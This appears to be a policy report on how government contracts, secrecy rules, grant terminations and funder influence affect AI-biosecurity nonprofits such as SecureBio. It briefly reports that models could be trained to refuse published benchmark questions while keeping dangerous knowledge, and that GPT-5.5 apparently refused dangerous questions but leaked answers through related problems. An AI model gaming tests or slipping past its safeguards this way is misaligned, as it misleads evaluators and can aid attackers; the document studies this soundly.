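The case for secrecy is strongest for test questions. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web, so a new model may memorise any questions and answers published there. A higher score would then no longer show greater ability. A developer could also train a model to refuse the published questions without removing the dangerous knowledge behind them. The AI Office, which regulates the companies, also wants tests they can't prepare for.

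Detailed findings can also help an attacker. A full report might reveal which model is most useful, where its safeguards fail and which parts of a task it handles best. Those details would help a company fix the model, but they could also save a malicious user a lot of trial and error.

Nonprofits accept these arguments without government pressure. Mueller and Donoughe list three SecureBio benchmarks as non-public, covering molecular biology, human pathogens and other biological skills. SecureBio's published paper on the Virology Capabilities Test shows that a group can explain a test without posting every question. SecureBio may have a commercial motive as well as a safety one, because it licenses evaluations to AI companies, and a private test is easier to sell than a free one.

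Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find, though. A benchmark with wrong answers in its key can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, and outsiders can't spot the error without seeing the questions. They also can't check whether the human experts used for comparison were competent. An agency might then restrict or approve a model because of a flaw in the benchmark that another virologist would have noticed.

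Governments may also pay for the same work more than once. UK AISI, CAISI and the AI Office have each sought their own biological tests. Separate tests have some benefit, since a leak from one wouldn't spoil the rest. But the governments could share methods and lists of topics, which would leave more money for questions nobody has written yet.

The most serious drawback of restricted contracts may be that a nonprofit that still needs donors can't show them what it has done. All the frontier developers have cited SecureBio's evaluations, and Mueller and Donoughe report that speakers referred to the Virology Capabilities Test throughout a congressional hearing on AI and biology. A foundation deciding whether to fund SecureBio can look at that record, but it can see almost nothing of what SecureBio did for CAISI. A nonprofit that spent three years on restricted contracts and then lost them might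 have little recent work to put in a grant application.

The best compromise is probably to keep the questions and detailed answers private and publish the methods, overall scores and known weaknesses. An attacker could still learn from a summary which model is strongest, but the companies' own system cards often reveal this too. Outside experts could check the questions under a confidentiality agreement. The nonprofit could also publish questions it has replaced, unless they are hazardous.

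### What a nonprofit can negotiate

A nonprofit should first ask for a publication term with a deadline. One option in the *Model Grant Funding Agreement* requires a grantee to request approval 10 working days before publishing and requires the department to reply within five working days. The department can approve the text, ask for reasonable edits, or refuse with written reasons. The grantee can challenge a refusal through the agreement's dispute procedure. Another option allows reasonable publicity, subject to confidentiality. Both options seem written for announcements and publicity material, so a grantee should ask whether they also cover scientific papers.

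UK AISI has already agreed to lighter terms in at least one programme. The Alignment Project agreement has no approval step in its publicity clause and mainly requires grantees to credit the department. It does restrict the department's confidential information, and its definition of that term includes anything either side develops during the project. A grantee would be safer if the agreement included a sentence confirming that the grantee's own results aren't the department's information. UK AISI might also want tighter terms for biology, where a careless paper could do more harm.

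Before signing a US government grant or contract, a nonprofit should get written confirmation of any ruling that its work is fundamental research. Louisiana Tech advises its staff to negotiate different wording when a clause threatens that status, and to point out if their part of a larger project is fundamental. A subcontractor could use the same argument. If SecureBio developed a general method for analysing DNA sequences as part of a Battelle project, it could ask to publish the method even if Battelle's own results were restricted.

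Dividing the work into an open project and a restricted one makes this easier. The U.S. Army's *Release of Information* (2010), a contract clause, sets separate rules for classified contracts, unclassified contracts with restricted release and unclassified contracts with unrestricted release. CAISI could similarly place one order for private questions and another for a public paper on how to write them. Separation costs money, because the restricted project may need its own computers and staff. In a team of five, the same scientist would probably work on both projects and have to remember which facts she could mention in public.

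Two other requests would place little burden on an agency. The nonprofit could ask the agency to agree at the outset on what a public summary will contain, such as the purpose, method, number of questions and overall result. It could also ask to show restricted but unclassified results to named funders and auditors under a confidentiality agreement. No public contract in AI biosecurity seems to contain either term, though few contracts are public.

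A nonprofit can negotiate more control over its results if it can afford to refuse the award. SecureBio has other funders and makes tests that few others can, so it could turn down a contract that required it to keep all its findings secret. A group that had just lost its main donor and had two months' salaries in the bank would probably have to sign.

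## What happens when the government's priorities change?

Favorable terms give a nonprofit little protection once an agency no longer wants the work. The agency can usually stop paying even if the nonprofit has done nothing wrong, and the nonprofit then recovers little more than the cost of work it has already done. Since 2025, American courts have also made it harder for grantees to get cancelled awards restored. AI biosecurity has mostly avoided such cuts so far. The American and British institutes kept testing models for biological risks even as governments changed and the institutes were renamed.

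### How the money stops

| What the agency does | Does it need a reason? | What the nonprofit can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Places no new order under a framework | No | Payment for orders already placed |
| Lets its option for another year lapse | No | Payment for work done in the current period |
| Cancels a funding round | Rarely | Usually nothing, not even the cost of bidding |
| Terminates a contract for convenience | No fault needed | Payment for finished work and the reasonable costs of stopping |
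| Terminates a grant | Yes, on grounds in the award's terms | Allowable costs so far, and commitments it can't cancel |
| Suspends or debars the nonprofit | Yes, with a chance to respond | Allowable costs so far, but no new federal awards |

A small nonprofit is most likely to lose money in one of the first three ways, and it would have little basis for contesting any of them. NIST alone decides whether to extend the CAISI agreements each year and whether to order anything under them. If SecureBio hired two evaluators in the hope of another order and none came, it would have to pay them from other funds.

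Applicants may have a claim if a law entitles them to the money. In *112 Genesee Street, LLC v. US* (Moore, 2026), a federal appeals court allowed more than 300 restaurants and other businesses to sue over grants they had applied for and never received. A research competition, in which the agency picks the projects it likes best, probably creates no such right.

A contractor gets more if the government ends a job halfway. Suppose NIST cancelled a $331,800 order when SecureBio had finished half the work. Under the usual terms for commercial services, NIST would owe about $165,900, plus reasonable charges that SecureBio could show resulted from the cancellation, such as a fee to release a subcontractor. It would not owe SecureBio the profit expected on the unfinished half.

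After the government terminates a grant, the grantee can generally charge later costs to it only if it committed to them before the termination, in good faith, and can't get out of them. Some of the rent on an unexpired lease may qualify, but the next year's salaries don't. A nonprofit that lost a three-year, $3 million grant after one year would have to find most of the remaining $2 million elsewhere or cut the work.

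Sometimes the agency never gets the money. Nonprofit Brief's *What the Continuing Resolution Means for Your Federal Grants* (2026) explains that the current stopgap law funds existing programmes at last year's rate but bars new ones unless it makes an exception. An agency that wanted to launch an AI-biosecurity grant programme this autumn would probably have had to wait. The President can also ask Congress to cancel funds so late in the fiscal year that they expire before it votes, a tactic called a pocket rescission. Roll Call reported that Senator Patty Murray regretted that the Senate's stopgap deal did nothing to restrict the tactic.

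### The August 2025 executive order

The government has long been able to terminate contracts for convenience, but most grants didn't clearly allow this. An agency normally ended a grant early because the recipient had broken the grant's terms or had agreed to stop. A clause from the end of the first Trump administration also lets an agency end an award that "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". No administration used that clause until 2025, according to Greenberg Traurig. The Congressional Research Service reports that the second Trump administration has since ended billions of dollars' worth of grants, often citing the termination terms in the agreements.

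On 7 August 2025 the President signed an executive order, "Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking", to give this power a firmer legal basis. It tells agencies to add a termination-for-convenience clause to all discretionary grants, whose recipients the agency chooses. An agency could then immediately end a grant that no longer served agency priorities or the national interest. Crowell & Moring's *Grant Slam* (2025) interprets the order as effectively an admission that most existing agreements didn't allow this.

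OMB's proposed grant rules of May 2026 would carry out the order across the government. When deciding whether to terminate an award, an agency would apply its current priorities, not those it had when it chose the project. It would have to give a brief summary of its reasons, but the proposal sets no minimum notice and gives the grantee no right to an internal appeal. An agency could also suspend a grant for up to 90 days without finding fault. A nonprofit that relied on such a grant for $50,000 a month would need about $150,000 of its own money to keep its team through a 90-day suspension.

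An elected government has a reasonable claim to stop paying for work it thinks is useless, and contractors have lived with this risk for decades. But contractors can build the risk into their prices. The proposed rules would expose grantees to the same risk, and a grantee that recovers only its costs can't charge for it. Senate Democrats object on different grounds, arguing that OMB would exceed its authority and weaken Congress's control of spending.

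The proposal drew almost half a million responses, according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026), and Congress has barred OMB from finalizing it before 11 December. Nonprofit Brief points out that agencies can still terminate grants under existing terms. Agencies can also try to widen their powers separately. Stone's *Ed. Dept. Would Have More Power to Cut Off Grants* (2026) describes new rules that would let the Education Department end current grants more easily. The department had ended more than $2 billion of grants the year before, often over courts' objections. It doesn't fund biosecurity, and it is unclear how far the agencies that do have changed their own grant terms. Two grants from the same year may have different terms, so a nonprofit should read the termination clause in each award it is offered.

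### Which court can hear a terminated grantee?

A grantee that thinks a termination was illegal would usually prefer to sue in federal district court, which can quickly order an agency to keep an award in place. The government says most such cases belong in the Court of Federal Claims, a specialist court that hears contract claims against the United States under the Tucker Act. That court can award money but generally can't order an agency to restore a grant.

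The Supreme Court mostly sided with the government in *NIH v. American Public Health Association*, an emergency order of 21 August 2025. Jenner & Block's *Grant Terminations and Court of Federal Claims Litigation* reports that four justices would have let the whole case proceed in district court and four would have sent all of it to the claims court. Justice Barrett's deciding vote meant that challenges to the termination of particular grants probably belong in the claims court, while challenges to an agency-wide policy can stay in district court.

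Lower courts have generally followed that division. In January 2026 the Fourth Circuit threw out injunctions protecting grants to nonprofits and local governments (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Climate Grants Were Legally Canceled, Appeals Court Says*, 2026). The case covered 38 grants (SC Lawyers Weekly, *Grants injunctions vacated for lack of jurisdiction and failed ultra vires claims*, 2026). In March the First Circuit found the administration's 2025 funding pause arbitrary but held that the district court couldn't order the government to pay the states the withheld money. Feldesman's *Another Federal Court Kicks Grant Terminations to Court of Federal Claims* (2026) notes that the claims court may not be able to repair the harm either.

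A challenge to a policy can still succeed in district court. An Illinois judge kept several states' case against an OMB directive ending more than $600 million in public health grants, according to Morgan Lewis' *GovCon Update* (2026). The states had asked the judge to declare the directive unlawful, not to order payment. A win wouldn't automatically restore any state's grant, so this route suits a state better than a small nonprofit that needs the money soon.

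Grantees have done better with constitutional claims. On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the administration's appeal over cuts to University of California research grants, leaving in place a Ninth Circuit ruling that the cuts probably violated the First Amendment (The Dispute Index, *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts*, 2026). The refusal doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but it would help a nonprofit in the Ninth Circuit's western states that lost a grant because of its opinions. In June another Illinois judge sent two organisations' grant claims to the claims court but thought their First Amendment claims could probably stay where they were (Law360, *Ill. Judge Says Claims Court Must Hear DEI Grant Fight*).

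The case to watch is *Climate United*, which concerns a $20 billion programme that paid nonprofits to finance clean energy. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) froze the money and terminated the grants, and its administrator alleged possible fraud. When a judge asked for evidence, the agency didn't supply it (Phillis, 2026, *Divided federal appeals court says Trump administration was wrong*). The nonprofits argued that the EPA had broken the law that created the programme, not merely a contract. On 4 August 2026 the full D.C. Circuit voted six to four to uphold an injunction protecting the grants. On 2 November the administration asked the Supreme Court to step in, and by 3 December the justices had not decided whether to take the case (Johansson, 2026, *EPA climate grants*).

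The nonprofits won their injunction in the spring of 2025, but they still can't spend the money because a separate agreement keeps it frozen during the litigation. An organisation that needed the grant to make payroll would have closed long ago.

According to Columbia Law School's *Court of Federal Claims*, the claims court treats a grant as a contract only if the agreement meets the standard conditions for one, such as binding promises on both sides. A grantee whose agreement failed that test might be unable to bring its claim in either court. Procurement contracts avoid most of this uncertainty. SecureBio would take a dispute over its CAISI order to the contracting officer, then to the claims court or a board of contract appeals.

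### The institutes' biological work

CAISI's small purchase of evaluations for chemical and biological dangers needed approvals under the President's cost-efficiency order of February 2025. NIST warned bidders that it couldn't make an award without those approvals and might cancel if they didn't come. It signed the agreements in August 2025, so the approvals presumably came through. Officials didn't publish their reasons, so we can infer little about how a larger request would have fared.

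NIST advertised the purchase for the US AI Safety Institute and still signed the agreements after the institute had become CAISI. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change in June 2025, he named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as risks the centre would concentrate on.

Britain had made a similar change that February. Ministers said the renamed AI Security Institute would focus on threats such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, not on bias or free speech. Deloitte won its £950,000 contract for chemical and biological tests in the same month. The biology work clearly continued, but neither institute seems to publish a separate budget for it, so we can't tell whether spending rose or fell.

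It probably survived because both governments already saw bioweapons as a security problem. A nonprofit that tested models for bias might have lost a customer in each country in the same year without doing anything wrong.

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project shows that a funder can lose interest in a programme without turning against its subject. The first round funded more than 60 projects, with grants of £50,000 to £1 million, and the institute had expected to reopen the programme in summer 2026. *The Alignment Project* now says the institute is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to offer other academic grants. The institute hasn't said why. Having more than a dozen other backers, including the Canadian and Australian governments, OpenAI and Anthropic, didn't guarantee the project a second round.

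Existing grantees keep their awards, but anyone who held a job open for the summer round has no claim to funding. A nonprofit outside a university also can't assume it will qualify for the "academic" grants that come next.

### BARDA's mRNA cancellations

In August 2025 the US health department announced it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects, worth almost $500 million, at BARDA, its agency for pandemic medicines. The department terminated contracts with Emory University and the company Tiba Biotech, removed the mRNA work from some other contracts, and rejected or cancelled proposals from companies including Pfizer and Sanofi. It let a few projects near completion continue.

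Each organisation's losses depended on how far it had got in the funding process. Emory could claim for work it had already done, while a company whose proposal BARDA rejected had probably spent months on it for nothing.

The department didn't accuse these organisations of misusing money. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said mRNA vaccines didn't protect well enough against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu. Many scientists disagreed, partly because mRNA vaccines are among the fastest to design and make when a new virus appears. An agency can favour biodefence and still abandon one approach to it. SecureBio's detection team, for example, could lose a federal award if a new official thought testing in hospitals was a better investment than testing wastewater.

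### EcoHealth Alliance

EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that studied wildlife viruses to help prevent pandemics, is probably the closest precedent for an AI-biosecurity nonprofit that comes to depend on public money. Most of its income came from federal awards. NIH paid for its work on bat coronaviruses, and DTRA gave it tens of millions of dollars for research on animal diseases abroad.

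EcoHealth's downfall began with a 2014 NIH grant, part of which it passed on to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. In April 2020, as suspicion grew that the pandemic had started in that laboratory, a reporter asked President Trump about the grant and he promised to end it. NIH terminated it for convenience a week later. EcoHealth appealed, and in July NIH reinstated the grant but suspended all work under it. NIH also told EcoHealth to arrange an outside inspection of the Wuhan laboratory, but as a New York nonprofit, EcoHealth had little power to do so.

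NIH later found firmer grounds. HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum*, in which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explained its decision to debar EcoHealth, sets out these failures:

- EcoHealth had to tell NIH immediately if an altered virus grew more than ten times as fast as the original. A progress report described an experiment that had possibly crossed this line, and EcoHealth had sent no such warning.
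- It submitted that report on 3 August 2021, almost two years late. EcoHealth said a fault had locked it out of NIH's system, but NIH's records showed no lockout and logged visits on 72 separate days.
- It never supplied the Wuhan laboratory's notebooks, which NIH wanted in order to check the experiment. Its agreement with the laboratory lacked a required clause giving it access to records.
- A federal audit found $89,171 in costs that the grant shouldn't have paid.

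HHS suspended EcoHealth on 15 May 2024 and proposed to debar it. The suspension immediately made EcoHealth ineligible for new awards from any federal agency, including DTRA, while HHS considered the case for eight months. In January 2025, HHS debarred it for five years instead of the normal maximum of three. The five years count from the suspension and end on 14 May 2029.

EcoHealth contested the findings. It said it had already described the experiment in the previous year's report, and it repeated its claim about the lockout. NIH's experts compared the two reports and concluded that they probably described different experiments. Peter Daszak, EcoHealth's president, had also undermined the lockout claim in a 2021 email, writing that the group had assumed it no longer needed to file.

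The board dismissed Daszak in January 2025. EcoHealth also offered to appoint an independent monitor, train its staff and give up all research on recombinant viruses, which scientists make by combining genetic material from different strains. The HHS official wrote that the changes "came too late" and doubted that they were sincere.

Little public information is available about what followed. EcoHealth seems to have shut down in 2025, and its ban has more than two years left.

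### Separating the compliance failures from the politics

The 2020 termination looks political. It came a week after the President's promise, and NIH reached most of its detailed findings only after the termination. NIH withdrew the termination within three months, and federal auditors later called it improper.

The debarment is different because a late report, a missing contract clause and an explanation that the records contradict would be failures under any administration. HHS suspended EcoHealth under President Biden and debarred it three days before he left office. Democratic staff on the House committee investigating the pandemic concluded that EcoHealth hadn't caused it, but they also found that EcoHealth might have misled the government, and they doubted its claim that it had been locked out of the reporting system.

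Some of the politicians' claims go well beyond those findings. When HHS announced the debarment, the House Oversight Committee's Republican chairman, James Comer, said in the committee's *HHS Formally Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr. Peter Daszak* (2025) that a laboratory incident was the most likely origin of COVID-19. HHS's memorandum contains no finding about the pandemic's origin.

NIH accidentally left the virus-growth condition out of EcoHealth's award notice for 2017–18, the year in which EcoHealth said the experiment took place. HHS still treated the condition as applying throughout. If EcoHealth was right about the date, it was less clearly at fault on this point than the memorandum suggests.

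Politics probably determined how closely officials examined EcoHealth's grant. NIH didn't formally demand the overdue report until July 2021, when Congress and the press were already scrutinizing the grant. Without the pandemic, EcoHealth might have received only a stern letter. The penalty was also partly political, because Congress had passed a law restricting Pentagon money for EcoHealth's work in China, and HHS counted that law against EcoHealth when it set the length of the ban.

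AI biosecurity could become controversial. If someone used an AI model in an attack, investigators might examine every nonprofit that had tested the model and every federal award that funded those tests. A nonprofit can't control when its field becomes controversial, but it can keep its files in order in case that happens.

### How a foundation's departure compares

Foundations change their priorities too. They often let a grant run to its end and decline to renew it, sometimes making a final grant to ease the exit. The FTX Future Fund, which had supported biosecurity, was an extreme case. It collapsed within days in November 2022, along with the cryptocurrency exchange that financed it, and left some promised grants unpaid. The exchange's bankruptcy estate later asked some recipients to return gifts.

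The main difference between losing government funding and losing foundation funding is how much money the nonprofit already has. Suppose a foundation and a government agency each promise $1.2 million for a year and change their minds after three months. If the foundation paid up front, the nonprofit still has $900,000 and can look for another donor. If the government pays a month or two in arrears, the nonprofit has a claim for $100,000 to $200,000 for past work and nothing for the months ahead.

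Grantees have more formal protections with government funding than with foundation funding. The government has to follow its own rules, explain a debarment and answer in court, whereas a grantee usually can't make a foundation explain why it didn't renew a grant. But the *Climate United* grantees have been relying on those protections since early 2025 and still can't draw their money. A foundation also can't ban a grantee from getting money from other foundations, although donors do talk to one another.

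Neither foundations nor government agencies are clearly safer funders. Their risks are at least partly independent, because a US election doesn't necessarily change what a foundation wants to fund. A nonprofit funded by both is therefore less likely to lose all its funding at once than one that has replaced its foundation with an agency.

### What protects a nonprofit?

Reserves are the most flexible defence. SecureBio got its first CAISI order about six and a half months after the buyer's first public notice, and the winners of the EU contract waited almost ten months from theirs. A nonprofit that lost $1 million a year of public income would need roughly $540,000 to $830,000 to keep its staff through a similar wait, and most of this would have to come from donors. A fund of perhaps $250,000 would at least let it give staff three months' notice. No realistic reserve would have kept EcoHealth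 running for five years without federal money.

Working for several governments protects a nonprofit against an election or a budget fight in one of them. A change in US policy wouldn't end SecureBio's work for the EU AI Office. Working for several agencies in one government offers much less protection, because a federal debarment covers them all and a shutdown can interrupt most of them at once. A US debarment doesn't legally apply in Europe, but British and EU buyers can exclude bidders for serious misconduct and would probably ask about the debarment. Each extra government also adds another set of accounts and terms to manage, which may be too much for a team of five.

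A nonprofit can limit its losses cheaply by staggering the end dates of its awards. If it has three $500,000 awards that end in different years and one agency doesn't renew, it loses a third of that income and has time to adjust before the next decision. Staggering takes some planning in the United States, where renewals are often due by 30 September, the end of the fiscal year. It doesn't protect against termination for convenience, which can happen at any time.

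A nonprofit can take some precautions at almost no cost. It can claim its expenses every month, so that an agency never owes it much, and avoid signing a three-year lease when its award lasts only one year. It can require access to records in every agreement with a partner laboratory. If a government website fails on the day a report is due, the nonprofit can email the report to the grants officer, as EcoHealth had done in earlier years. EcoHealth said it had tried to resolve the website problem by phone, but the investigators found no record that it had.

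## Does government money change what a nonprofit concludes?

Government money probably affects which questions a nonprofit asks more than what it concludes. In surveys, researchers who work for governments often report pressure to soften their findings, and most say they resist it. But they tend to report more favorably on a policy when the government helped write the questions. No one seems to have studied this in AI-biosecurity nonprofits, so the evidence comes from other fields, including criminal justice, regional development and central banking.

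### Four ways to influence a finding

A government agency can shape a nonprofit's conclusions through its choice of which study to fund, without asking anyone to lie. For example, a trial of whether an AI model makes biological attacks easier might show a large effect with novices, because the model teaches them basic laboratory skills, but a small effect with trained virologists. Both results could be accurate, and a minister could quote whichever one supported her position.

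| Route | Example | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer chooses the question | An agency orders tests of foreign models but not of domestic ones | The nonprofit's proposal, the final statement of work and any questions the agency turned down |
| The buyer edits the report | An official asks the nonprofit to move a safeguard failure from the summary to an appendix | Successive drafts and the official's comments |
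| The buyer decides on renewal | A nonprofit drops a criticism in the year its contract is up for extension | Findings before and after renewal decisions, compared with those of groups that had no contract at stake |
| The buyer hires from the same circle | Former colleagues write the test, take it and judge the results | Staff members' past jobs, and the findings of outsiders who use the same data |

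An investigator could find evidence of the first two in an agency's files. But people rarely write memos about criticism they decided to leave out, so researchers can usually detect the effect of renewal only by comparing many organisations. AI biosecurity has too few nonprofits for such a comparison.

### Who writes the questions?

The best evidence on this comes from Britain. *Evaluation under contract* (LSE GV314 Group, 2014) reports a survey of academics who had recently done commissioned research for the government, mostly evaluations of its policies. The group, students and staff at the London School of Economics, got 204 replies to 357 emails.

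| Who set the research questions | Respondents | Share whose report supported the policy |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers alone | 43 | 23% |
| The government | 80 | 50% |
| Both together | 44 | 57% |

The gap between the first row and the other two is too large to be chance, but influence may not explain all of it. Departments may leave researchers alone mainly when they study troubled programmes, which would attract criticism anyway. The academics also described their own reports, and the survey may have counted some reports more than once if more than one co-author responded.

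Helping to write the questions didn't make researchers any more critical. This could matter for the EU's CBRN contract, because the AI Office will take part in the workshops that set the risk scenarios and thresholds. A regulator has good reasons to attend, since it knows what evidence it can use. But FAR.AI and its partners could record which scenarios they proposed and which the AI Office dropped.

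### Pressure to change the findings

Officials also try to change reports after researchers have drafted them. In the British survey, 52% of respondents said the department had asked for at least one substantial change to their findings. About three-quarters of those reached a compromise, 20% made the changes as asked and 5% refused. Researchers who compromised were slightly more likely to produce a supportive report than those who weren't asked for changes (52% against 46%), but the difference could easily be due to chance. This is somewhat reassuring, though officials have the most reason to request changes to harsh drafts, so the comparison may hide some softening.

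In December 2017 a Dutch current affairs programme reported that senior justice ministry officials had interfered with research on the ministry's soft-drugs policy. The research came from the WODC, a formally independent centre within the ministry. The minister ordered an inquiry, and *Policy research under pressure* draws on the inquiry's interviews, emails and survey of 673 people.

About 29% of the WODC's own researchers (15 of 51) reported unwanted influence from officials in the previous two years, as did 23% of the university and other outside researchers who worked for it, so being outside the ministry gave them little protection. Only 3% of WODC researchers admitted to changing results for policy reasons, but 9% of outside researchers said they had seen WODC staff do it, though several may have had the same incident in mind. The 3% figure is probably too low, because researchers have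 an interest in remembering that they resisted pressure.

The problem extends beyond Europe. *Policy research under pressure* cites an American survey in which 42% of 950 professional evaluators had faced pressure to misrepresent findings, though presumably not all of their clients were governments.

### Renewals and careers

A nonprofit may also try to please a client because it wants the next contract. Asatryan, Birkholz and Heinemann (2024), in *Evidence-Based Policy or Beauty Contest?*, studied the EU's regional development spending, where the authorities that run programmes usually also commission the evaluations. They used a language model to rate the tone of 2,259 evaluation abstracts from −1 to 1, and got full survey answers from 213 of the evaluators.

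About 70% of the evaluations were positive. They were 12–13% more likely to be positive if the evaluator said sponsors typically joined discussions of methods, results and conclusions. Evaluations were also more favourable in countries where a few teams wrote most of them. Dominant teams may have grown close to the authorities, but according to the study, more competition might not help, because bidders could try to win by being agreeable.

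These are correlations, and well-run programmes might have both better results and more attentive managers. The study also had a government sponsor, the German finance ministry. Germany pays more into the EU budget than it gets back, so the ministry may have welcomed evidence that EU spending gets flattering reviews. The authors disclosed the sponsorship, and it doesn't make the finding wrong.

Research on central banks tests the effect on careers more directly. *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) compared 54 studies of quantitative easing, in which central banks buy bonds to stimulate the economy. Every study by central bank staff found a statistically significant effect on output, but only half of the academic studies did. Central bank economists who reported larger effects also had better career outcomes afterwards. An estimate one standard deviation higher was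 associated with a rise of about half a step on a six-point career scale.

The gap in findings may be smaller than it looked. *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited* (Weale and Wieladek, 2023) repeated the analysis with methods that give less weight to extreme estimates. In the simplest comparison, the gap in the peak effect on output fell from 0.16 percentage points to between 0.02 and 0.06 and was no longer statistically significant. Weale and Wieladek had an interest in the result, since the original sample included their own work from the Bank of England. But they confirmed that central bank authors used more positive language and that authors with larger estimates tended to have better careers.

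Fabo and colleagues also suggest a harmless explanation, in which people who believe in a policy choose to work for the institution that carries it out. The same probably happens in AI biosecurity. Most people who join CAISI, SecureBio or Coefficient Giving already think that AI could make biological attacks easier. If so, replacing a foundation's money with a government agency's might not change a group's conclusions much, because both funders would be paying people who already agreed with them.

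### Evidence from think tanks

For a policy institute such as NTI | bio, think tanks are a closer comparison than central banks. In *No such thing as a free donation?*, Egeland and Pelopidas (2022) examined the funding of 45 leading foreign policy think tanks and conducted interviews. Almost all 45 took money from companies that work on nuclear weapons or from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence. The interviews suggested that this money limited what analysts felt free to write. Inkstick's *nuclear weapons stakeholders threaten independent analysis* quotes a company's grant manager who wasn't much interested in the research but hoped that recipients would think twice before harming the company's interests. But because almost every think tank took such money, the study had no comparison group without it.

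The newest figures come from *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026), published by the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that campaigns for military restraint. It covers 75 American think tanks. In 2024 foreign governments gave them more than $25 million, and companies that supply the Pentagon gave another $7 million. The institute suggests that this money might explain why so many of them backed the war on Iran. The tracker can't show that, because it records donations but doesn't test whether think tanks without such donors took a different view.

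American government money is much more concentrated. The Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money* counted at least $1.49 billion in US government funding for think tanks since 2019, of which $1.4 billion went to RAND. The others shared about $90 million, so there is little evidence on how a small American policy institute behaves when the government is its main funder.

In 2016 the government of the United Arab Emirates paid the Center for a New American Security $250,000 for a study of drone exports. The center's chief executive sent the Emirati ambassador the proposal and asked whether it was "what you had in mind", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Weapons makers, foreign states lavish $32 million on US think tanks*. The published study argued that American reluctance to supply drones was pushing countries towards China. The authors may have believed all of it, but the Emirati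 government had helped choose the subject and had seen the proposal.

### How far this applies to AI and biology

Most of these studies involve a sponsor that wants favorable findings about its own policy. CAISI and the AI Office mainly pay for tests of other people's products, so they have less reason to want a particular answer. A benchmark with an answer key also gives evaluators less room to soften their findings than a written evaluation of a job-training scheme does.

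Someone still has to interpret the scores. Mueller and Donoughe call it an open question how benchmark performance translates into real-world risk, and a client's preferences could affect the answer. An institute that wants a bigger budget might welcome an alarming result, while an administration that opposes strict AI rules might prefer a reassuring one.

The older research applies much better when a nonprofit judges the government itself. Suppose a congressional committee asks SecureBio whether voluntary testing by CAISI protects the public well enough. SecureBio would be assessing a customer, and it might also win more orders if Congress expanded testing. SecureBio could still give honest advice, but the committee should know about both interests.

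In Europe, the main conflict of interest is between SecureBio's clients. SecureBio helps the AI Office build tests for regulating AI developers, while some of those developers license its evaluations or pay it to assess models before release. Suppose SecureBio tells a developer that its new model's safeguards are adequate, and a year later the AI Office's test suggests that they aren't. SecureBio would have commercial and reputational reasons to defend its first assessment. It would also know the AI Office's private test questions, which the developer would want to see.

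Foundation money also creates ties. SecureBio evaluates Anthropic's models, and its donors include people who work at Anthropic. Coefficient Giving funds both SecureBio's AI team and many of the advocates who cite its results.

### SecureBio's separation policy

SecureBio faced a similar conflict before it accepted its largest grant, $17.2 million from the OpenAI Foundation that it may spend only on detection. The foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI, and the two have almost identical boards. SecureBio announced that its AI team has separate leadership, budgets and deliverables from the detection team, and that it evaluates models solely on their merits.

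Some evidence suggests that the separation worked. In April 2026, while the grant was still pending, the AI team published a critical assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On several benchmarks, the model appeared to refuse a dangerous question but then gave away the answer by solving a closely related problem. OpenAI had also paid the costs of that assessment. However, one critical report doesn't rule out assessments gradually becoming more generous, which a SecureBio employee has publicly described as the real worry.

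The two teams aren't completely separate, either. Mueller and Donoughe report that the AI team helped the detection team build a tool that sorts suspicious genetic sequences for human review. The teams also share an executive director, who presumably wants both to have enough money.

The same design would suit some government clients. If DTRA funded SecureBio's outbreak detection, the AI team could criticise the Pentagon's AI policy without risking its own budget. But CAISI and the AI Office both buy from the AI team, which also works for developers. To separate those clients, SecureBio would have to split the AI team, with some staff testing models for companies and others building tests for regulators. Both halves would need the same benchmarks and probably the same few virologists. A nonprofit with five staff would be too small to split this way.

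An agency can also treat SecureBio as one organisation despite any internal division between its teams. An official who disliked a report from the AI team could decline to renew a contract for detection work.

SecureBio's rules for assessing models might be easier to extend to governments. SecureBio refuses any payment that depends on the results, chooses its own methods and keeps control of its public reports. Developers see a report before publication and may ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they can't remove unfavourable findings. The rules address AI developers and have no equivalent section on government clients. SecureBio could apply most of them to agencies, though governments, unlike companies, sometimes have a legal power to withhold results.

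### What a nonprofit gains from government work

Public money can make a nonprofit more independent of the companies it tests. A group that depends on fees from OpenAI and Anthropic has a reason to judge their models leniently. With enough income from CAISI or the AI Office, it could survive losing a developer's business. SecureBio now has two major government contracts for biological evaluations, though neither alone is large enough to make that possible.

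Government work could also improve the research. Intelligence agencies may know which groups have tried to make biological weapons and where they got stuck. An evaluator with that information could test whether an AI model helps with the steps that have stopped real attackers, instead of guessing which ones matter. Most of these nonprofits would need security clearances first.

A finding that a government commissions also goes to someone who can act on it. If SecureBio's tests show that a model is dangerous, the AI Office can restrict the model, which a foundation can't do. According to Mueller and Donoughe, SecureBio has also briefed CAISI staff who work on biological standards and presented to a committee that advises the US government on export controls. Some of these invitations may have come from its expertise rather than its contracts.

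But a powerful client may not listen. Asatryan and colleagues found that EU countries with worse evaluations were not set to receive less regional funding in the next budget. In the British survey, only 4% of academics agreed that ministers would act on research that contradicted their views.

### Do the safeguards work?

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard. SecureBio's public reports state whether a developer paid for an assessment. They could also disclose government funding and say who chose the questions, which the British survey suggests may matter more than who paid. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends maximum transparency by default.

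In an international survey cited by Responsible Statecraft, only 35% of North American think tanks disclosed their funding sources, compared with 67% in Asia. Some disclosure rules also treat public money as harmless. The Babraham Institute's *Financial Conflict of Interest Policy* requires scientists to report work-related travel that someone else pays for, except trips paid for by government bodies. Even full disclosure only gives readers a reason to be careful, because they can't tell from it how far a finding is off, or in which direction.

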